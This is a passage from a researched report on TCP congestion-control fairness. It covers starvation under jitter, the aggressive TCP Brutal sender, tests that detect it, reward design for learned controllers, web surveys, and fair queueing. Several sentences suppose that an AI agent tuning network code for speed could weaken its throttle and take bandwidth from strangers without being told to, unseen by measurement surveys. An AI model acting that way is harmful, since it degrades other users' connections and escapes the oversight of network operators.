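Two flows can end up with very different rates even when both follow the same algorithm exactly. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proves this for algorithms that try to keep queueing delay low, including BBR.

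These senders must work out their rate from very small differences in delay. If a sender tries to keep four 1,500-byte packets in the queue, as the older algorithm Vegas might, those packets cause half a millisecond of delay on a 96-megabit link and a twentieth of a millisecond on a 960-megabit link. An error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore make the sender's rate wrong by a factor of ten. Packets often wait for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck queue, such as a busy operating system or a Wi-Fi device that collects several ACKs before sending them. On Wi-Fi, this jitter can reach tens of milliseconds.

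The theorem compares the jitter with the algorithm's own precision. On a perfect path, such an algorithm settles into a range of delays. Let δ be the width of that range and *D* the largest delay that jitter can add. The result is then:

- If *D* > 2δ, then for any ratio *s*, some pattern of jitter gives one flow at least *s* times the throughput of the other.

The proof uses two links with very different capacities on which the algorithm settles at almost the same delay. With the right jitter, one flow on a shared link behaves as if it were on the slow link and the other as if it were on the fast one. The imbalance persists because the delay each flow measures doesn't cause it to change its rate. The theorem covers every deterministic algorithm of this type that uses at least some fixed fraction of the link, even if that fraction is only 1 per cent.

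On a path with a 100-millisecond round trip, the range for PCC Vivace, a research algorithm, is 5 milliseconds wide, so jitter slightly over 10 milliseconds is enough. BBR's range is 25 milliseconds when it paces itself by its bandwidth estimate, but zero when its limit on in-flight data constrains it. In experiments with BBR, PCC Vivace and another research algorithm, Copa, Arun and colleagues produced throughput ratios of ten to one between flows with equal propagation delays. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur. It assumes that jitter can follow the worst possible pattern, which may be rare in real networks.

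One remedy is to let delays vary more, by at least half the expected jitter. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents another, the first algorithm with a proven limit on unfairness under jitter. Existing senders infer their whole fair rate from a noisy signal such as delay or loss. An FRCC sender uses the signal only to infer how many flows share the link. It measures the link's capacity separately and divides it by the number of flows to get its rate, so jitter can distort only part of the calculation. In tests, a Linux version consistently shared the link fairly where other algorithms starved some flows.

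This protects honest senders from accidents, but not from a sender that transmits more than the calculation allows. Arun (2022) wrote in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* that a better algorithm might let operators do without fair queueing, at least where no flow is malicious. Starvation also makes defectors harder to catch, because a flow that gets ten times as much throughput as its neighbour may be following the same rules.

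### TCP Brutal and Hysteria

Hysteria, a program for getting around Internet censorship in China, carries a user's traffic through a server abroad. One of its algorithms is deliberately designed not to throttle. It sends at the download speed the user enters, regardless of network conditions, and sends more when packets are lost to make up for them. To deliver 50 megabits per second, it must transmit 52.6 if 5 per cent of packets are lost, and 62.5 if 20 per cent are.

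In late 2023 Hysteria's developer released its algorithm for TCP as well, under the name TCP Brutal. It drew wide criticism, including from David Reed, an early developer of TCP/IP. The developer replied in *My response to the recent controversy about TCP Brutal* (2023), which traces the project to 2015. The developer was then a student without networking expertise, and noticed that packet loss on international connections stayed the same at any sending speed, up to the provider's own limits. By ignoring loss, the new program could stream high-definition video through a cheap rented server in Japan. The developer later added BBR to Hysteria, found it more elegant and considered dropping the original algorithm, but users reported that the original was faster.

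The post acknowledges that Brutal "essentially breaks congestion fairness by taking bandwidth from other users". The developer had chosen the name as a warning and promised clearer documentation, but refused to withdraw the software. The developer argued that China's few government-controlled links abroad are so crowded that direct downloads can run at 2 or 3 kilobytes per second, that the government does not want to improve them for people who evade its censorship, and that Brutal had done more good than harm.

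Replies to the post were divided. One called it unethical to justify unfair rate control by pointing to censorship, which is a separate problem from congestion. Another argued that the border links give priority to customers who pay more. If so, ordinary users don't relieve the congestion by slowing down, because higher-priority traffic keeps the link full.

That argument could excuse Brutal if it describes the links correctly. The observation that inspired the program is a weaker excuse, because on any link with thousands of users, as in any commons, each user will find that loss hardly changes with their own speed. One student's test couldn't show what would happen if most users ran the same program.

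The developer also thought Brutal was very unlikely to spread, because applications have to support it and users have to set the bandwidth by hand. Both obstacles are switching costs of the kind Christin and colleagues described, and an AI agent could overcome them.

### Detecting a sender that ignores congestion

In *Is Custom Congestion Control a Bad Idea for Circumvention Tools?* (2025), Wang, Xue and colleagues tested Hysteria and TCP Brutal on a 100-megabit link with a 60-millisecond round trip and 5 per cent random loss. Their version of the square-root formula allows a loss-sensitive sender about 0.9 megabits per second on such a link, and it predicted CUBIC's rate well in most of their tests. Hysteria and Brutal, set to 100 megabits per second, kept to that rate. The first version of BBR sent at a similar speed, and it was faster than Hysteria and Brutal when they were set to a lower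 rate. High speed on a lossy link therefore doesn't prove that a sender ignores congestion.

Wang and colleagues built a two-stage test that an operator of equipment on the path can use to tell them apart. The first stage selects flows that send more than five times as fast as the formula predicts, which include Hysteria, Brutal and most BBR flows. In the second stage, the operator halves the available bandwidth mid-transfer. BBR settles at the new rate within a few probing cycles. Hysteria and Brutal detect only the added loss and send even faster, so the test flags any flow that still exceeds the original bandwidth two seconds later.

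The tests ran eight kinds of sender, each under 1,260 combinations of round-trip time, loss rate and link speed, for a total of 10,080 ten-second flows.

| Sender | Flows | Flagged as ignoring congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteria | 1,260 | 1,257 |
| TCP Brutal | 1,260 | 1,257 |
| BBR | 1,260 | 16 |
| Five other standard senders | 6,300 | 0 |

Such crude defection is easy to spot, at least in a laboratory where the operator knows the link's speed and loss rate, but subtler defection would go undetected. A Reno sender that cut its window by only an eighth would still send at less than three times the rate the formula used here predicts, so the first stage would class it as normal. A user who opened four ordinary connections would also go undetected, because each connection behaves correctly.

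Wang and colleagues warned developers of circumvention tools that a censor could use the same test to find and block such tools. They recommended standard algorithms instead, noting that BBR performs nearly as well when loss is below 20 per cent. Users of these tools therefore have a selfish reason to use standard algorithms, but only because someone on the path may be looking for them and can cut them off. The experiments measured how recognisable the senders are, but not how much capacity other users lose to them.

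### What a learned controller is rewarded for

Some newer congestion control algorithms use reinforcement learning instead of a fixed rule such as halving the window. The program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Other users influence what it learns only to the extent that they affect the reward.

Ağlamazlar, Eken and Geçici (2025), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm*, used a reward with two parts:

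- reward = α × throughput − β × round-trip time

A small neural network trained on a simulated 2-megabit bottleneck had about the same throughput as CUBIC and a 46 per cent shorter round-trip time. It lost almost no packets, while CUBIC lost about 500 in a ten-second run. The simulation had only one sender, so the whole queue consisted of that sender's own packets. The network was reducing its own delay, which is not evidence of consideration for other flows. On a shared link, the formula does not count the capacity that other flows lose or the delay they suffer.

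The program's available actions are also a concern. At each step it can keep its window unchanged, add 1,500 or 4,000 bytes, or subtract 150 bytes, a tenth of a packet. The largest possible cut is therefore the same for every sender, whereas AIMD cuts larger windows by more. A trained program could still learn to shrink large windows more often than small ones, but the reward gives it no incentive to. Ağlamazlar and colleagues left tests with competing flows to future work. They worked at three Turkish secondary schools with standard simulation and machine-learning software, which suggests that building a new throttle now takes few resources.

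Designers can also write fairness into the reward. In Xing and Shahzad (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control*, each application chooses its own goal, such as high throughput or low delay. The program then computes a score:

- score = α × min(*C* − largest gap in throughput, 0) + (1 − α) × improvement towards the goal

The gap is the largest difference between the application's throughput and any other application's. *C* is the gap the network's manager will tolerate, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of fairness. The reward is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

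Suppose two applications get 1.5 and 0.5 megabits per second, the manager tolerates a gap of 0.2, and the faster one has just improved its throughput by 0.3, after a small allowance for random variation. The fairness term is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. With α at 0.5, the score is −0.25 and the program learns to avoid the action it just took. With α at 0.2, the score is +0.08 and it learns to repeat that action. The value of α therefore determines whether the program learns to cooperate or to take more for itself, and at zero the score doesn't account for other users at all.

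Xing and Shahzad tested this only among flows that used their own system. When every application's goal was high throughput, Jain's fairness index was between 0.88 and 0.95 in three simulated networks. For two flows, an index of 0.89 would mean a split of about two to one. When every application's goal was low delay, the index was above 0.99. The fairness term also depends on every application's throughput, which an ordinary Internet sender doesn't have. A server on the local network collects this data and does the training, so the system is closer to central management than to voluntary restraint among independent senders.

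Code written by a language model raises a similar problem. The finished program may contain no reward, but whoever chooses between versions is scoring them, possibly only on the user's own speed. An agent that tunes its network code by trial and error could end up defecting without being told to. In most of the game-theoretic models, a weaker throttle speeds up the sender's own transfer, so each trial would favour it. To catch this, a tester would have to run the code beside ordinary CUBIC flows and measure the harm to them as well as the new flow's speed.

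### What a few long flows leave out

Most of these experiments use a few transfers that never run out of data. Sarpkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real applications, faster links or more varied round-trip times. With very large buffers, BBR and CUBIC can take minutes to settle, so the average share depends on how long the test runs. Sarpkaya and colleagues used five-minute transfers in their ten-flow tests because the nine seconds used in an earlier study were too short.

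A web page that loads in two seconds finishes before it reaches a stable share of the bandwidth, so it gets whatever the long flows leave at that moment. Scherrer and colleagues point out that the split between BBR and CUBIC is much more unequal at the extremes of their oscillation than on long-term average, and that this matters for short flows. A short CUBIC transfer that starts while BBR is at its peak may finish before CUBIC's share rises again.

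Test machines also tend to have spare processing power, which cloud servers may lack. Elmenhorst and Aschenbruck (2026), in *2BRobust*, ran single flows over a 100-megabit link from virtual machines, which share a physical computer with others. When the virtual machine got 10 to 25 per cent of the processor's time, no version of BBR had a median speed above 11 megabits per second, while CUBIC filled the link in nearly all cases. An algorithm that dominates competing flows in a laboratory could therefore do badly on a busy server. Their fix makes BBR send faster when it detects a shortage of processor time. They criticised an earlier fix because it might be unfair to other flows if the processor suddenly became free again.

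A testbed also can't show how often such encounters happen on the Internet, because the researcher decides which algorithms compete, how many flows each has and how crowded the link is. In practice, two long flows with different algorithms may rarely share a full bottleneck, or a single provider's choice may put the same algorithm on millions of connections at once.

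## What senders do on the live Internet

Researchers can often tell which congestion control algorithm a website uses by downloading from it over a link they control and recording how the server reacts to delay, loss or a change in capacity. Most popular sites whose algorithm they can recognise run CUBIC, BBR or Reno. Large companies often switch algorithms. They also modify them and sometimes exceed the limits in the standards, but there is little evidence of popular sites that never slow down.

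### Surveys of website algorithms

*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra, Sun and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the 20,000 most popular websites between July and October 2019 with a tool called Gordon. Gordon starts a download, withholds all ACKs and counts the packets that arrive before the server resends one, which gives the size of the first window. It then opens a new connection, acknowledges that many packets and counts again to get the next window. It repeats this many times, introducing a packet loss and a change in bandwidth along the way, and compares the resulting curve of window sizes with those of known algorithms.

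CUBIC ran on 31 per cent of the sites, and BBR had reached 19 per cent within three years of its release. Mishra and colleagues expected some version of BBR to overtake CUBIC.

By 2023 Gordon could identify the algorithms of only 4 per cent of sites, largely because websites treated its hundreds of connections as an attack. In *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) introduced Nebby, a less intrusive tool that drops no packets. Nebby adds delay close to the client, so that most of the data in transit has already passed the point where the tool records it. The amount in transit then rises and falls in a pattern typical of each algorithm. Nebby identified the right algorithm in 96.7 per cent of trials on servers the researchers had set up. They then surveyed 20,000 sites from five regions between June and October 2023 and compared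 the results with earlier surveys.

| Share of sites (%) | 2001 | 2011 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reno and its close relatives | 82 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| CUBIC | – | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| BBR, all versions | – | – | 19 | 11 |
| Akamai's own algorithm | – | – | 6 | 7 |
| Not recognised | 17 | 4 | 12 | 17 |

BBR's share fell less than it appears to have. The 2023 figures average all five regions, and by then 14 per cent of sites used different algorithms in different places. Amazon's main site, for example, used CUBIC in Mumbai and BBR elsewhere. In Ohio, where BBR was most common, its share fell only from 18 to 15.5 per cent. The two lists of popular sites also shared only about half their entries. Of the 2019 BBR sites that Nebby measured again, 86 per cent still ran BBR's first version and 12 per cent had gone back to CUBIC. Mishra and colleagues read the stalled growth as support for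 their earlier model, in which BBR's advantage shrinks as more sites adopt it.

Another survey from autumn 2023 produced a contrary result. In *CCAnalyzer*, Ware, Philip and colleagues (2024) recorded how each site's packets filled a queue and matched the pattern with examples from known algorithms. They started with 10,000 popular web addresses, but a third did not respond and others were too far away or too slow to measure. Of the 3,273 sites they matched to an algorithm, 87 per cent ran the first version of BBR and 11 per cent ran CUBIC. They classified 1,595 sites hosted by Cloudflare as running BBR and six as running CUBIC, although the Nebby survey had found many Cloudflare sites moving to CUBIC.

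Nebby fetches one large page, while CCAnalyzer sends many parallel requests to keep the server busy for 20 seconds, and a hosting company may use different algorithms for different requests. Akamai, which delivers content for thousands of websites, told Mishra and colleagues in 2019 that it ran at least six algorithms and could switch between them in the middle of a connection. One of the tools may also misclassify some sites. Later papers don't settle the matter. *Internet Connection Splitting* (Yuan, Rossman and Winstein, 2025) lists Amazon, Akamai, Meta and Cloudflare as users of BBRv1 for TCP, while *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still calls CUBIC the dominant algorithm, but neither includes a new survey.

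Counting sites also hides how concentrated traffic is. In 2019 Mishra and colleagues estimated that BBR carried over 40 per cent of Internet traffic, based on one industry firm's figures, which put Google's services at 39 per cent. The same firm's figures for 2022 put Google at only 14 per cent, Netflix at 14 and Facebook at 6. The 2019 estimate may therefore be badly out of date, or the two sets of figures may count traffic differently. Google used BBRv3, Netflix a version of Reno and Facebook CUBIC. A decision by any one of these companies affects more traffic than decisions by thousands of smaller sites.

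### QUIC and the meaning of a name

The surveys name an algorithm, but two programs that use the same name can behave differently. This matters most for QUIC, because each developer writes congestion control from scratch. Mishra and colleagues list scores between 0 and 1 for how closely QUIC versions match their Linux counterparts. For CUBIC, LiteSpeed's version scored 0.95, Meta's 0.9, Google's 0.6, Cloudflare's 0.08 and Mozilla's 0. A version with a low score could be either gentler or more aggressive than the Linux one.

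Yuan and colleagues compared three QUIC programs with Linux TCP on emulated networks. Implementations of the same algorithm differed in their basic speed and in how strongly they reacted to loss and delay. The BBRv3 implementations showed no common pattern. Some companies had worked out BBR's rules from the Linux code because the specification was unfinished. Yuan and colleagues want developers to pass shared performance tests before claiming to conform to an algorithm. Otherwise, a developer can call a program CUBIC without knowing whether it backs off as CUBIC should.

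Some operators no longer choose one fixed algorithm. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system that automatically adapts congestion control to each service and network. Software that adjusts its own throttle is therefore already in use, though the companies that run the servers control it.

### The starting-speed dispute

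Slow start begins with a burst called the initial window, which the server sends before any ACK returns. Jacobson's version sent one packet. By 2002 the standard allowed a little more, under a formula that a participant in *3 packet TCP window limit?* (2010), a Linux mailing-list thread, quoted to correct someone who remembered it as "around 4k":

- initial window = min(4 × packet size, max(2 × packet size, 4,380 bytes))

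With the usual 1,460 bytes of data per packet, the limit is three packets. In 2010 the software developer Ben Strong noticed that Google and Microsoft were exceeding it. kdawson's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Google, Microsoft Cheat On Slow-Start*, brought his findings to a wide audience. A commenter whom other readers identified as John Nagle put Google's burst at at least eight packets and Microsoft's at 43, and thought 43 was too many.

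A larger initial window helps most with short downloads over long distances. Saffron (2012), in *why upgrading your linux kernel will make your customers much happier*, gives the example of sending 34 kilobytes from New York to Sydney, which takes about 24 packets. If the window doubles every round trip, a server that starts with three packets needs four round trips. One that starts with ten needs two, and one that starts with 43 needs one.

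Slashdot readers disagreed about whether this was cheating. Some pointed out that the 2002 standard describes its limit as optional and never uses "must" about it. Others replied that the option replaced an older, compulsory limit of two packets, which still applied to anyone who did not use the option. The second reading fits the text better, so both companies were outside the standard. Google, however, had already published its test results and submitted a draft to the IETF that would let everyone use a larger window. Strong asked whether other developers should enlarge their windows too or leave Google with the advantage in page-load time.

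Google's engineers also argued that the limit had stopped working. Chromium's *An Argument For Changing TCP Slow Start* notes that browsers opened six connections to each domain, which gave them six initial windows. SPDY, the web protocol Google was developing, used one connection per domain and so started with a sixth as much data. The limit therefore put SPDY at a disadvantage for using fewer connections. In *HTTP today circumvents TCP Slow Start*, a post on SPDY's mailing list, Mike (2010) claimed that web pages were already getting the equivalent of more than 50 packets and suggested that the specification might be "just wrong".

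Large senders used bigger initial windows before an IETF specification allowed them. In 2012 Saffron was confident that the IETF would accept ten packets, because Google and Microsoft already used larger windows on their servers, Linux had adopted the change and SPDY needed it. In April 2013 the IETF published Chu, Dukkipati and colleagues (2013), *Increasing TCP's Initial Window*, an experimental specification by four Google engineers that allowed ten packets, with instructions for senders to return to the old limit if they detected problems. The engineers kept it experimental because of "lingering concerns" about side effects on other flows. *Latency and Throughput Optimization in Modern Networks* (2020) reports that going from four packets to ten sped up web responses by up to 10 per cent.

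Some companies then exceeded the new limit. *Congestion Control in the Wild* (Kunze, Rüth and Hohlfeld, 2019) reports that content delivery networks had tuned TCP beyond the recommended values and examines how this affects fairness. The engineer Eskildsen measured initial windows of about 30 packets at Fastly, GitHub Pages and Vercel.

The episode is best described as a breach that led to a revision of the rule. The companies that broke the rule also had the traffic to test a new one and the engineers to write it, while a small website could only copy them or wait. The episode also resembles, in a mild form, the race for a "faster TCP" that Floyd had feared, since senders exceeded the limit both before and after the IETF raised it. But a large initial window affects only the first round trip. The server still slows down once it detects congestion, so these breaches are weak evidence of what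 would happen if companies stopped backing off.

### Parallel connections

Browsers could open six connections without anyone's permission, although an older web standard had recommended two. SPDY's successor, HTTP/2, lets a browser load everything from one domain over a single connection, but pages usually draw on several domains. Mishra and colleagues observed up to six connections at once during sessions on YouTube, Twitch and most of the other media and call services they tested. Over a whole session, YouTube opened 81 connections and Twitch 118. Many of these carried adverts, images or other small files, and some were to different companies' servers, so the count alone doesn't measure how much capacity a service takes.

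Large downloads are a clearer case. Mega, a file-sharing service, runs a program in the user's browser that splits a file into chunks and downloads five at a time. Operators of fast research and business networks use the same method. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* compares transfers over one connection with transfers over ten. An AI agent can open parallel connections without modifying TCP by using ordinary programming tools to fetch several files at once.

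### BitTorrent's decision to yield

BitTorrent, in which users download pieces of a file from one another, is a file-sharing system of the kind Briscoe objected to. Around 2010, however, the popular BitTorrent program µTorrent began to use a new protocol that slows down to make room for other traffic. The IETF published the protocol's method in 2012 as an experimental specification called Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT).

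A LEDBAT sender treats the lowest recent delay on a path as the delay without a queue, and attributes anything above that to queueing. It allows a target of up to 100 milliseconds of queueing delay and adjusts its window accordingly:

- change per round trip = (target − queueing delay) / target, in packets

With a target of 100 milliseconds, LEDBAT's window grows by half a packet per round trip when the queue adds 50 milliseconds of delay and shrinks by half a packet when it adds 150. The window never grows faster than Reno's, and a loss still halves it. A CUBIC flow keeps filling the queue past the target, so a LEDBAT flow on the same link slows down and leaves CUBIC most of the capacity. When the CUBIC flow ends, the queue drains and LEDBAT uses the free capacity. If the router's buffer is too small to cause 100 milliseconds of delay, LEDBAT slows down only after a loss and competes much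 like Reno.

This restraint was partly self-interested. File sharing on a home connection mostly slowed down the same household's web pages and calls, and a user whose browser stopped working could close the file-sharing program. Delay also matters little for downloads that run overnight. A developer has much less reason to choose such a protocol when the task is urgent or when the people slowed down are strangers on a distant link.

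### Live services in competition

*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) measured how real services share a full link, which surveys of algorithms do not. The services included YouTube, Netflix, Dropbox and Microsoft's OneDrive. Two computers each used one service through an ordinary browser, and their traffic shared a link of either 8 or 50 megabits per second. The researchers equalized round-trip times at 50 milliseconds and ran every pair at least ten times, for ten minutes each. Most of the results date from June to September 2023.

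They compared each service's throughput with its max-min fair share, which is half the link unless one service needs less. On average, the losing service got 72 per cent of its fair share. On the slower link, the median loser got 69 per cent, and about one in five got half its share or less. On the faster link, the median was 86 per cent. Even two copies of the same service often shared the link unequally.

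Mega and YouTube both used versions of BBR but had opposite effects on their competitors. The percentages below show how much of their fair share services and test flows got on the 8-megabit link.

| Competing flow | Against Mega | Against YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 34 | 124 |
| CUBIC test flow | 34 | 127 |
| Reno test flow | 37 | 128 |
| OneDrive | 43 | 143 |
| Dropbox | 62 | 126 |

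YouTube sends its video over one connection and lowers the picture quality when capacity is scarce, which leaves more for other traffic. Mega uses five connections, and on the 50-megabit link it cut OneDrive to 16 per cent of its fair share. The number of connections doesn't fully explain this, because CUBIC and Reno got 80 to 90 per cent of their fair share against five plain BBR flows on that link, but only 22 to 27 per cent against Mega. Philip and colleagues think the cause is that Mega waits for all five chunks to arrive before requesting the next five. The resulting bursts fill the queue, CUBIC and Reno back off, and the next burst comes before they have recovered. More than 15 per cent of the link went unused in these tests, so Mega did not use all the capacity its competitors lost.

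When the researchers doubled the router's buffer, Reno and CUBIC got over 90 per cent of their fair share against Mega. The same service can therefore seriously harm competing traffic on one home connection and do almost no harm on another. Results against one competitor were also a poor guide to results against another. Reno got 22 per cent of its fair share against Mega, and the video service Vimeo got 58 per cent of its fair share against Reno, yet Vimeo got its full share against Mega.

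Users also notice such competition when they load web pages or make video calls. On the slow link, YouTube's home page took 21 seconds to load beside Mega, compared with 8 seconds alone. In video calls, 40 to 90 per cent of packets arrived later than an international guideline allows when the competitor was Mega or used a loss-based algorithm such as CUBIC. Studies of BBR usually find that CUBIC is harmed, but here it causes harm because it fills the queue.

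The figures come from a deliberately congested link at one university, with only two services running at a time, so they do not measure how often people suffer such losses at home. But they show that a developer's choice of an accepted algorithm is not enough to make the whole service considerate of other traffic.

### What outsiders can infer about intent

An unequal split of bandwidth doesn't show which service caused it. Philip and colleagues distinguish how much pressure a service puts on others from how readily it gives way. YouTube does badly against almost every other service, mostly because it gives way easily. The researchers treat the unfairness they found as an accident of complicated software, and it surprised most of the operators they spoke to. The explanation is plausible even though operators have an interest in appearing surprised, since engineers usually test their own service's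 speed and leave fairness to the people who wrote the algorithm.

Later changes are also hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, YouTube's throughput against a BBR test flow rose by 172 per cent and Google Drive's by 46 per cent. Google confirmed that it had tuned YouTube's QUIC settings and moved Google Drive to BBRv3 in that period. An outsider could measure these increases but not tell whether Google wanted fairer sharing, a faster service or both. A routine Linux update also changed how a BBR test flow shared bandwidth with YouTube and Dropbox, though a company might have installed it without thinking about congestion control.

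Senders that seem to ignore congestion are the most suspicious cases. In the 2019 survey, zhihu.com, a Chinese question-and-answer site, let its window grow very large and kept it there despite losses and changes in bandwidth. Another 493 sites (2.5 per cent of the total), excluding those hosted by Akamai, did not react to a loss introduced for the test and gave readings too inconsistent to classify. These might include deliberate defectors, but the first version of BBR also ignores single losses, and faulty software or equipment in front of the server could produce the same result. Mishra and colleagues learned what Akamai was doing by asking the company.

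Ferreira, Ware and colleagues (2024) built a program that searches for a formula to describe a recorded transfer, and it found simple expressions for 9 of the 16 algorithms supplied with Linux. Even a perfect formula would describe what a sender does without explaining why, but testers can look for harm without knowing the motive. Ware and colleagues have since built HarmGen, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for conditions in which one algorithm harms another. In 300 experiments, it found harm about as severe as an ordinary sweep found in 3,500.

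All of these studies depend on senders behaving normally while being measured. Websites recognised Gordon's unusual connections and blocked them, so a sender could also hide its usual behaviour by slowing down when it recognised a measurement tool. The surveys also test popular websites sending data to a client, so they leave out people who run TCP Brutal on a rented server and clients that send false ACKs, and they would miss an AI agent that changed the congestion control on its own uploads.

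## Why the Internet has not collapsed, and how much is enforced

The Internet's 1986 collapse has not recurred, although senders can cheat and some have. There are explanations for why so few senders cheat and for why those who do cause so little damage. The second kind would still apply if many more senders cheated.

### Defaults, motive and opportunity

Most people never choose a congestion control algorithm. Linux made CUBIC its default after researchers published it in 2008, and a significant fraction of TCP connections used it before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. A few kernel developers had changed how millions of machines throttle their traffic, without the owners doing anything. Kunze and colleagues note that a few large companies also deliver most content, so a handful of engineering teams decide how most downloads behave.

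Defaults explain the behaviour of ordinary users well, but not that of companies with their own network engineers. Many senders that can easily change their throttle have done so. Download programs open parallel connections, users of Hysteria enter their own speed, and large websites raised their initial windows without waiting for permission. Mishra and colleagues observe that companies have increasingly modified algorithms or written their own since BBR and QUIC arrived. But almost all of these companies' senders still slow down when the network is congested.

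In slides for their work on cheating receivers, Savage and colleagues suggested that cheating requires both motive and opportunity. Web servers could send too fast but had little motive, because they had an economic incentive to share. Browsers had a motive, since users want faster pages, and the researchers' own cheating client showed that they also had the opportunity, although they had seemed to lack it because they only receive data.

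Receivers had the opportunity to cheat after 1999, so a lack of opportunity can't explain why they stayed honest. A likelier reason is that most people use browsers from a few large companies, and at least one of these, Google, also runs servers that a dishonest browser would overload. A company that runs servers also has good reason not to flood a link that its own visitors use, but this doesn't stop it from taking a small advantage. Google and Microsoft, for example, had enough motive to exceed the limit on initial windows.

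### What the standards body can prevent

The IETF published guidelines for reviewing new congestion control algorithms in 2007 and replaced them in 2025. The new guidelines require an algorithm to stop or back off fully under extreme congestion, for example by falling to one packet per round trip and then waiting longer and longer between packets. The IETF also asks designers to examine what happens when some senders don't comply.

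However, the IETF concedes in the same document that deployment is "not, in fact, gated by the publication of the algorithm", and CUBIC and BBR both spread first. The first version of BBR failed one of the criteria because, when several BBR flows shared a link whose buffer held less than about 1.5 times the data on the path, they caused sustained packet loss. Google fixed this in later versions. Review may have helped by giving critics a common standard, but it did not keep the faulty version off the Internet.

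Testing before release is also limited. Weyulu (2025) points out that designers usually test algorithms in simulations, on laboratory equipment or on a small set of real network paths, and that good results in these tests don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Review is therefore the weakest of these explanations for compliance. It reaches only developers who care about the IETF's opinion, and they were unlikely to switch off congestion control anyway.

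### The argument that flows rarely compete

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) proposes that competition between congestion control algorithms rarely determines how much bandwidth a flow gets. Two flows compete in this way only if they share a bottleneck and their packets wait in the same queue. The paper distinguishes this contention from congestion. Thousands of short web transfers can overload a link and cause heavy losses, yet each may end before its algorithm affects the others.

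Part of the argument is commercial. ISPs in the United States sell between 3 and 11 plans each, at prices from 20 to 120 dollars a month. They want customers to pay for higher speeds, so they limit each customer to the speed of their plan and keep customers from slowing each other down. They also have reason to keep shared links from filling up, and many expand their links to other networks to keep usage below 60 to 70 per cent of capacity. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, members of Internet exchange points in Europe and the United States increased their capacity by up to 20 per cent.

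The rest of the argument is that demand is limited. Most flows are short enough to fit in the sender's existing window. Most of the data is video, which needs only a limited rate. Even streamed video games use no more than 20 to 30 megabits per second, less than a typical broadband line provides in many regions. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier measurement study in which the application, the host or the receiver limited the speed of more than 60 per cent of traffic. A more aggressive algorithm would not make that traffic faster.

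Brown and colleagues' own data add little to this. They took almost 10,000 speed tests from June 2023 and discarded 5,761 that had too few data points. Of the remaining 4,133 flows, the application or receiver had limited 4,008, and another 90 probably ran over mobile networks, which isolate users. Most of the last 35 had few sudden speed changes that might indicate a competing flow. But the filter removed any flow that the application or receiver had limited at any point, even if it had competed with another flow the rest of the time. They acknowledge that such data cannot settle the question. They propose a test that varies the speed of a probe flow and checks whether other traffic responds, but they had tried it only on one emulated link.

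One objection is that ISPs separate customers, not the flows of a single customer. The IETF's *Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput (L4S) Internet Service* says that a scheduler usually divides shared links between households, businesses or mobile users. Within each of these, the Internet has always relied on senders' self-restraint. Mega harmed other services under these conditions in the tests by Philip and colleagues, because both services shared one home-sized link. Brown and colleagues accept that such cases occur, for example when a software update runs beside another large download, and suggest that users could install fair queueing at home.

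Another objection is that queues also form outside the home. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (Singh, Sarpkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined packets on a 100-gigabit link between Los Angeles and Dallas in November 2025. At moderate or high load, many packets followed each other with no gap, which implies they had just left a queue there or further upstream. This weakens the claim that access links are almost the only place where flows can compete, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because many short flows could form such a queue without any two long flows contending for bandwidth.

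Measured enforcement also covers only part of the Internet. Brown and colleagues cite studies that found ISPs dropping traffic above a set rate on 7 per cent of measured paths, and 77 combinations of an ISP and an application that the ISP slowed down. Other methods of limiting customers are harder to detect, so enforcement is probably more common than these figures show, but nobody has shown that isolation is universal.

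Even so, limited demand and isolation between customers are the best available explanation for why defectors do so little damage today. They explain the early Internet less well, because Brown and colleagues say ISPs introduced isolation when the network became commercial. In the years just after 1986, shared code probably mattered more. Brown and colleagues also suspect that companies have responded to isolation by writing more aggressive algorithms. If they are right, they recommend that designers worry less about fairness, but following that advice would leave flows less protected wherever isolation is missing.

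### Fair queueing, step by step

Nagle's proposal to serve hosts in turn now has a widely used descendant called FQ-CoDel. It has been part of Linux since July 2012, and several Linux systems, including OpenWrt for home routers, use it by default. Hoeiland-Joergensen, McKenney and colleagues (2018), in *The Flow Queue CoDel Packet Scheduler and Active Queue Management Algorithm*, describe how it works:

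1. The router reads five items from each packet: the source and destination addresses, the two port numbers, which identify the programs at each end, and the protocol. It combines them with a secret random number to choose one of 1,024 queues, so packets of the same flow always go to the same queue.
2. It records the arrival time and adds the packet to that queue. If all the queues together hold more than 10,240 packets, the router drops up to 64 from the front of the largest queue.
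3. Each queue has a credit of 1,514 bytes, about one full-sized packet. When its turn comes, the router sends packets from it until the credit runs out, then renews the credit and moves on. A flow with packets a third of that size can send three per turn, so small packets are no disadvantage.
4. Queues that have only just become active go before queues with a backlog. This favours phone calls, typed commands and other light traffic.
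5. Before sending, the router checks how long packets in the queue have been waiting. If the wait stays above 5 milliseconds for about 100 milliseconds, it begins to drop or mark packets.

A sender that ignores these drops mainly lengthens its own queue. Two flows can land in the same queue by chance, but with 100 flows on the link, each has a 91 per cent chance of having its own queue.

FQ-CoDel is less effective against users who open extra connections, because each connection gets its own turn. In the table, ten customers share a hypothetical 100-megabit link. Nine have one connection each, and the figures show how many megabits per second the tenth receives. All ordinary connections have the same round-trip time and always have data to send.

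| What the tenth customer does | Plain queue | Fair queueing by flow | Fair queueing by customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens one ordinary connection | 10 | 10 | 10 |
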